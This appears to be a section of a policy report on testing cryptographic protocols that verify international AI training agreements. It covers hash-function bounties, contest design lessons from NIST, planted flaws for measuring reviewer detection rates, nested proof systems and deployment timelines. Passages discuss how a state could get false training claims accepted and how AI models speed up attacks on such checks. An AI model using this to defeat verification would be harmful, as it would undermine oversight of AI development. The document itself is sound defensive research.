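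The Ethereum Foundation wanted to use Poseidon widely, so it began paying for the scrutiny that a competition would have provided. Its *ZK Hash Function Cryptanalysis Bounties* offered $200,000 in 2021 and 2022 for attacks on several new hash functions. A program devoted to Poseidon followed in November 2024 with a fund of $500,000, according to *Cryptanalysis Bounties and Research Grants* (Ethereum Foundation, 2024). The budget exceeded $1.5 million by May 2026, according to the conference talk *Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative 2024–2026* (Khovratovich, 2026). Khovratovich helped design Poseidon, but its designers took no part in awarding the money.

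In the 2025 program, researchers won ten prizes worth $69,000 for attacks on weakened versions, while three more, worth $40,000, went unclaimed. *Claiming bounties on small scale Poseidon and Poseidon2 instances* (Bak, Bariant and colleagues, 2026) describes the algebraic methods behind several of the claims. In April 2026, someone also won $32,000 for finding two inputs to the full function that agreed on three output numbers. Each number has about 31 bits, so comparing the outputs of roughly 2^46 random inputs should find such a pair without exploiting any weakness. Finding a pair that agrees on seven numbers, which carries a $512,000 prize, would take about 2^108 inputs by the same method.

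The most important result came outside the prize challenges, in February 2026, when Simon-Philipp Merz and Àlex Rodríguez García bypassed several cipher rounds of Poseidon2, the faster version published in 2023. Their attack substantially reduced the security margin of the recommended version but did not break it, and the Foundation returned to the original Poseidon for its new challenges.

The Ethereum Foundation then gave up on Poseidon for Ethereum's core network. Ivezic (2026), in *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash*, reports that the Foundation paused its $992,000 collision prize on 1 August, and that its researcher Justin Drake announced a move to SHA or BLAKE on 13 August. Nobody had broken a recommended version of Poseidon. New proof systems had become fast enough with ordinary hash functions that Ethereum no longer needed a specialized one. One of them, Flock, can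 prove 42,100 SHA-256 steps a second on a single laptop core. But Flock is a prototype for batches of hashes, so it does not show that AI training proofs could switch to ordinary hash functions with as little extra computation.

The program produced useful scrutiny but not a settled estimate of Poseidon's strength. Simula's *Strengthening trust in the cryptographic algorithm "Poseidon"* still called Poseidon's security "currently unclear", and Khovratovich said in May that its use in Fiat-Shamir was "largely unexplored". The money attracted attackers to the challenges it paid for but did less to resolve the questions that proof systems depend on.

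### How much attention the protocols have had

The next table compares SIKE with proof-of-training-data. The SIKE figures cover six papers that attacked the problem with auxiliary points, from Galbraith and colleagues' attack on reused keys to Robert's paper of August 2022. They count each named author once and omit side-channel attacks. The proof-of-training-data figures run to July 2024, when *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed independent tests of the protocol's claims as future work.

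| | SIKE, to August 2022 | Proof-of-training-data, to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Time since publication | 11 years, counting from SIDH | 1 year |
| Attack papers | 6 | 0 known |
| Named attackers | At least 10 | 0 known |
| Prize money | $50,000 | None known |

Both columns leave out unpublished failures and attempts by AI models, and outsiders may have attacked proof-of-training-data since 2024.

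Proof-of-learning received more attention than its successor. Choi and colleagues cite three papers that attacked it or forged its records, all within about two years, a faster rate than SIKE's six in 11 years. Researchers were therefore willing to attack a training protocol, at least when it was new and easy to break. The repaired successor may be harder to attack or have attracted less interest.

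Blockchain systems provide some reason for confidence in zero-knowledge proofs of training, because they use many of the same components and protect large sums of money. However, the circuits for language models are new, and zkLLMPoT had been public for only about two months by early December 2026. The $1.5 million budget for Poseidon was 30 times Microsoft's prize for SIKE, and it covered one hash function, not a complete proof system.

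### False claims and exposed secrets

If soundness fails, a state can get false claims accepted until the other side learns of the flaw. Once the flaw becomes public, the verifier can ask for new proofs under a repaired protocol, if the prover has kept its records and the old commitments still bind it. A new method of finding hash collisions would undermine those commitments only if the prover secretly knew the method when it made them.

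If the proofs' secrecy fails, the verifier can try to extract weights or data from every proof it has saved, just as an eavesdropper can try to decrypt recorded traffic once its encryption is broken. Old weights may lose much of their value as models improve, but training data could contain military or personal information that stays sensitive for decades.

Designers can partly control which failure is more likely. A commitment can hide its contents even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, or prevent even such an attacker from changing them, but it cannot do both. Unconditional hiding seems the better choice for weights and data, because states can repeat a proof but cannot take back a leaked secret. The verifier must then trust that the prover could not break the commitment's hardness assumption when it made the commitment. Proof-of-training-data in its present form offers no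 such choice, because the verifier receives the data and weights directly, and a single dishonest inspector could copy them.

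## How verification protocols could be publicly tested

Protocols for verifying AI training could face the same kind of open attack as NIST's candidates. The contest's rules would influence which designs people attack and which ones win. Bernstein, who has organised and entered competitions, argues that badly chosen rules can make a contest select weak schemes.

### How contest rules create risk

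Bernstein worries mainly that there are too few analysts. A contest attracts more analysts, but it also attracts designs that nobody would otherwise have written, so each design may get no more attention than before. After NIST cut the AES field to five ciphers, outsiders had nine months to send final comments. NESSIE, the European evaluation project, called the effort spent on the five "very limited" compared with the 17 person-years IBM had put into DES. In eSTREAM, a European contest for stream ciphers, the organisers asked analysts to concentrate on 10 of the 27 designs in the second phase. F-FCSR was not among the 10 but became one of eight winners. Attackers then broke it using 13 megabytes of its output, and the organisers removed it five months after choosing it.

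Rewarding speed is also risky, because an easy way to make a cipher faster is to remove rounds. Bernstein lets p(M) be the share of designs that outsiders break within M months, and p(∞) the share they will ever break. If an organiser waits 36 months and picks a surviving design at random, the chance that it is breakable is

(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36)).

In his made-up example, outsiders break 100 of 1,000 designs in the first 36 months and another 10 over the next 12 years. So at least 10 of the 900 designs that survived the first 36 months, or 1.1 percent, were breakable. If faster designs are more likely to be among those broken later, picking the fastest survivor is riskier than picking one at random.

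The criteria can shift too. In NIST's AES tests on one processor, the cipher CRYPTON took 669 clock cycles and Rijndael took 809. Schneier's team measured 345 for CRYPTON and 291 for Rijndael, which reverses the order. Late changes are harder to judge because they can introduce flaws or remove them. NIST declined to add rounds to Rijndael partly because testers would have had to repeat their work. Bernstein's answer is a public benchmarking program that lets anyone change the number of rounds and rerun the tests.

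NIST's practice has a good defence. A cipher that is too slow may go unused. From 2015 Android required phones to encrypt their storage, but exempted those that ran AES at 50 mebibytes a second or less, and a faster alternative arrived only in 2019. Dropping candidates early gives analysts more time for the rest, and NIST added two rounds to its post-quantum contest when it still had questions. Its experts can also see which attacks are getting close to succeeding, which is not included in Bernstein's formula.

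Bernstein tried to do better with CAESAR, a contest for authenticated encryption that he announced in 2013. Designers had to explain their choices and analyse how someone could hide a weakness in the design. A committee of specialists had to base its decisions on published analyses, and teams that privately lobbied its members risked disqualification. The contest took a year longer than planned, partly because designers and analysts asked for more time. The committee chose six schemes, including Ascon, which later won NIST's lightweight cryptography contest. By Bernstein's account, 43 months later nobody had published a problem with any of the six.

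CAESAR had its own weaknesses. The committee did not define the three uses it was choosing ciphers for until after the contest had begun. Three of its members, Hongjun Wu, Bart Preneel and Phillip Rogaway, had helped design winning schemes, which is hard to avoid in such a small field. Bernstein did not require the committee to publish its own analyses, because he thought this would discourage people from joining. A contest for an arms-control protocol could not do the same, since a rival state would want reasons it could check.

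### A procedure for verification protocols

Governments could adapt these lessons as follows:

1. **Reuse tested components.** A protocol that uses SHA-3 for its commitments leaves reviewers free to study the circuits and the claims about how training behaves. Designers should have to justify any new component by more than its speed.
2. **Freeze a complete specification.** It should include every circuit, every input to every hash, the reason for each constant and an exact definition of successful cheating. Programmers should not have to fill in gaps, as they did in the six proof systems that OtterSec broke.
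3. **Publish scaled-down challenges.** One challenge could be to get a false training record accepted for a small model, using less computation than honest training takes. The designers should define these versions themselves. When Fluri and colleagues used an AI model to shrink existing schemes, it sometimes introduced new flaws. One shortened hash function ignored the last part of each message.
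4. **Pay for attacks and for documented failures.** A useful report on a failed attack would list the methods tried, the time and computation spent, and the point where each attempt failed. CIRG has asked AI companies for similar records.
5. **Restart the clock after each change.** The new review should cover the changed part and everything that depends on it. Automated attacks would make repeating much of the work cheap, as Bernstein's benchmarking program did for speed tests.
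6. **Fix a stopping rule in advance.** For example, the review could end after 18 months without a serious new attack, provided that at least five independent groups have reported on each component. Without such a rule, a state that wants no agreement can always ask for more time, and one in a hurry can stop too early.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that openness about a protocol helps a state look for ways to fool the checks, and suggests keeping some details confidential. The best details to keep secret are those that change with each inspection, such as which training intervals the verifier will rerun. If the algorithm itself were secret, the inspected state could not judge whether the checks were sound or contained a back door.

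Others have proposed parts of such a procedure. In 2026 IFP, a US policy institute, recommended a contest in which teams run AI on small clusters and sign mock agreements. Teams would win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. IFP accepts that no mock contest could match the effort of a state's intelligence services. It also estimates that barely 50 people work on AI verification worldwide.

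IFP also wants prizes for faster cryptographic proofs about AI. Its model is ZPrize, which paid out more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography and achieved average speedups of 2.3 to 11.3 times. Bernstein's warning about speed applies here, because leaving an equation out of a circuit can make its proofs faster. An organiser could hold back most of the prize until the winning design has survived a period in which people are paid to attack it.

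Hardware tests have already begun. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an independent red team, a group hired to attack the system. The team sets its own test plan without showing it to the company first, and the results become public even if the system fails. The first setup uses two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's own pilot, which checks declared work by rerunning it. These projects test whole systems on real machines, so they could catch problems that a review on paper would miss, but they do not replace cryptanalysis of the proofs.

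### What a clean review is worth

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a new protocol has a 50 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, and that reviewers find 80 percent of such flaws. Of 100 protocols like this, 50 are flawed and reviewers catch 40. The 60 that pass include 10 flawed ones, so a protocol with a clean review still has a 17 percent chance of being flawed. If p is the chance of a flaw before the review and d is the detection rate, the chance afterwards is

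p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

| Chance of a flaw before review | Reviewers find 50% | Reviewers find 80% | Reviewers find 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| 80% | 67% | 44% | 17% |

NIST's post-quantum contest suggests that 50 percent is not too pessimistic a starting estimate. By Bernstein's standard, which counts theoretical breaks, about 33 of the 69 submissions had failed by 2023. Attackers found 21 of those failures in the first 13 months, a detection rate of 64 percent. The true rate was lower if any of the other submissions have undiscovered flaws.

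A second review helps most if the two teams miss different flaws. If the second team also finds 80 percent of flaws and misses them independently of the first, two clean reviews reduce the chance of a flaw from 50 percent to about 4 percent. But if one flaw in ten takes mathematics that neither team knows, as the attack on SIKE did for most cryptographers, two clean reviews leave a 10 percent chance. Adding more teams that lack the same knowledge could never bring it below 9 percent. Hiring a specialist from another field would help more than hiring a third team of the usual kind.

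### Measuring the detection rate with planted flaws

The detection rate in these calculations is a guess, but organisers could measure part of it. Before publishing the specification and code, they would insert some flaws of their own, such as a missing equation or a value left out of a hash, and publish a hash of the full list of these flaws as a commitment. After the review, they would reveal the list, count how many of the flaws reviewers had found, and remove them all. Both states would have to check the removals, because a planted flaw left in place would be a back door.

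If reviewers found 16 of 20 planted flaws, the best estimate of their detection rate would be 80 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 56 to 94. If the chance of a real flaw was 50 percent before the review and reviewers found none, the chance that one existed would fall to between 5 and 30 percent. Finding 80 of 100 planted flaws would narrow that range to between 11 and 23 percent. Counting the planted flaws each reviewer found would also help organisers decide whom to pay for failed attacks, since a reviewer who missed every planted flaw in a circuit should not earn much for reporting that the circuit is sound.

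Planting flaws works best for mistakes that organisers already know how to make. They could not have planted a flaw like SIKE's in 2017, because nobody knew that kind of flaw existed. A high score would therefore be good evidence about circuits and software, but weak evidence about a hardness assumption or a claim about how neural networks learn.

Benchmark scores are easier to get but are a poor substitute. In the test by Fluri and colleagues, Mythos 5's score on known breaks rose from 42 of 49 to 47 when it had 16 hours for each scheme instead of two. Breaking SIKE took 8.9 hours in the longer run. The score therefore depends on the time allowed, and it covers only schemes that people had already broken. For the schemes with no known practical break, nobody knows how many flaws they contain, so the number of successes does not give a detection rate. The scoring also gives no credit for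 a weakness that a model identified but could not exploit in time, even though a human reviewer could have acted on it.

### Using two proof systems

States could also guard against a missed flaw by requiring two proofs of the same claim from different proof systems. If either system is sound, a false claim fails at least one check. The two systems need separately written circuits, because an equation missing from both would let the same false claim pass both checks.

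The prover has to give both systems its secret data, so a leak in either one exposes that data. To avoid this, the prover can nest the proofs. It proves the claim with the first system, keeps that proof private, and uses the second system to prove that it holds a valid first proof. The verifier sees only the second proof. If the second system leaks, it reveals at most the first proof, which exposes none of the secret data as long as the first system is zero-knowledge. But a soundness flaw in either system now lets a false claim through.

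The table assumes that each system has a 5 percent chance of being unsound and a 5 percent chance of leaking, and that all these failures are independent. The figures are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Chance that false claims can pass | Chance that secrets leak |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 5% | 5% |
| Two proofs side by side | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| One proof nested in another | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Two nested pairs side by side, four systems | 0.95% | 0.5% |

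Using four proof systems reduces both risks and takes less computation than it might seem, because only the two inner proofs have to cover the training run. The outer proofs cover the much smaller job of checking an inner proof. But the program that does this checking computes hashes, which may make it too complex for the known repairs to Fiat-Shamir, so it would be safer for the verifier to supply the outer systems' random challenges live. Reviewers would also have to check four sets of code, so for most claims two well-studied systems would probably be better than four that few people have read.

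### How long testing would take

NIST's four contests took between 4 years 2 months (AES) and 7 years 9 months (SHA-3) from the formal call to the first finished standard. Published proposals for verifying AI agreements have similar timescales. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that verification features for AI chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and 4 more years to deploy widely. It puts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature methods.

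*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the US and China reach an agreement in 2029 and pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. The next table assumes that a contest starts in January 2027 and that deployment in chips begins only after testing. The AI-assisted schedule is a guess, and allows a year to agree on a specification, three six-month cycles of attack and repair, and six months for approval.

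| Pace of testing | Tested standard | Widely deployed in chips |
|---|---|---|
| AES | March 2031 | March 2035 |
| SHA-3 | October 2034 | October 2038 |
| AI-assisted (illustrative) | January 2030 | January 2034 |

None of these schedules produces a tested standard by 2029, and only the AI-assisted one completes deployment before 2035. A protocol that runs as ordinary software could skip most of the four years of deployment. States could also start making hardware during the review, but they might have to replace it.

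AI speeds up the search for attacks much more than the other steps. Two governments would still take as long to agree on a specification, and people may still need weeks to check a theoretical attack. AI also gives a cheating state better tools, so a review in which 2027 models find no flaws may offer little assurance in 2035. States would have to repeat the automated attacks with each new generation of models.

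*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends running pilots first, then attacks by world-class teams, then manufacture, to make the best use of the few available experts. Automated attacks are cheap enough to start on the first draft, which would leave the experts more time for problems that models cannot solve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that if work starts only after a catastrophe, there may not be enough time for steps that must be done in sequence.

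Repairing a protocol during a pause would be even harder. In Gan's illustrative model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader when the pause begins, but only 5.7 months two years later, because its computing power keeps growing. The first round of NIST's post-quantum contest took 13 months. If someone broke the protocol in the second year of a pause, a rival could catch up before a replacement had passed one round of that length. The states would need a second tested protocol already installed, or inspectors ready to take over during repairs.
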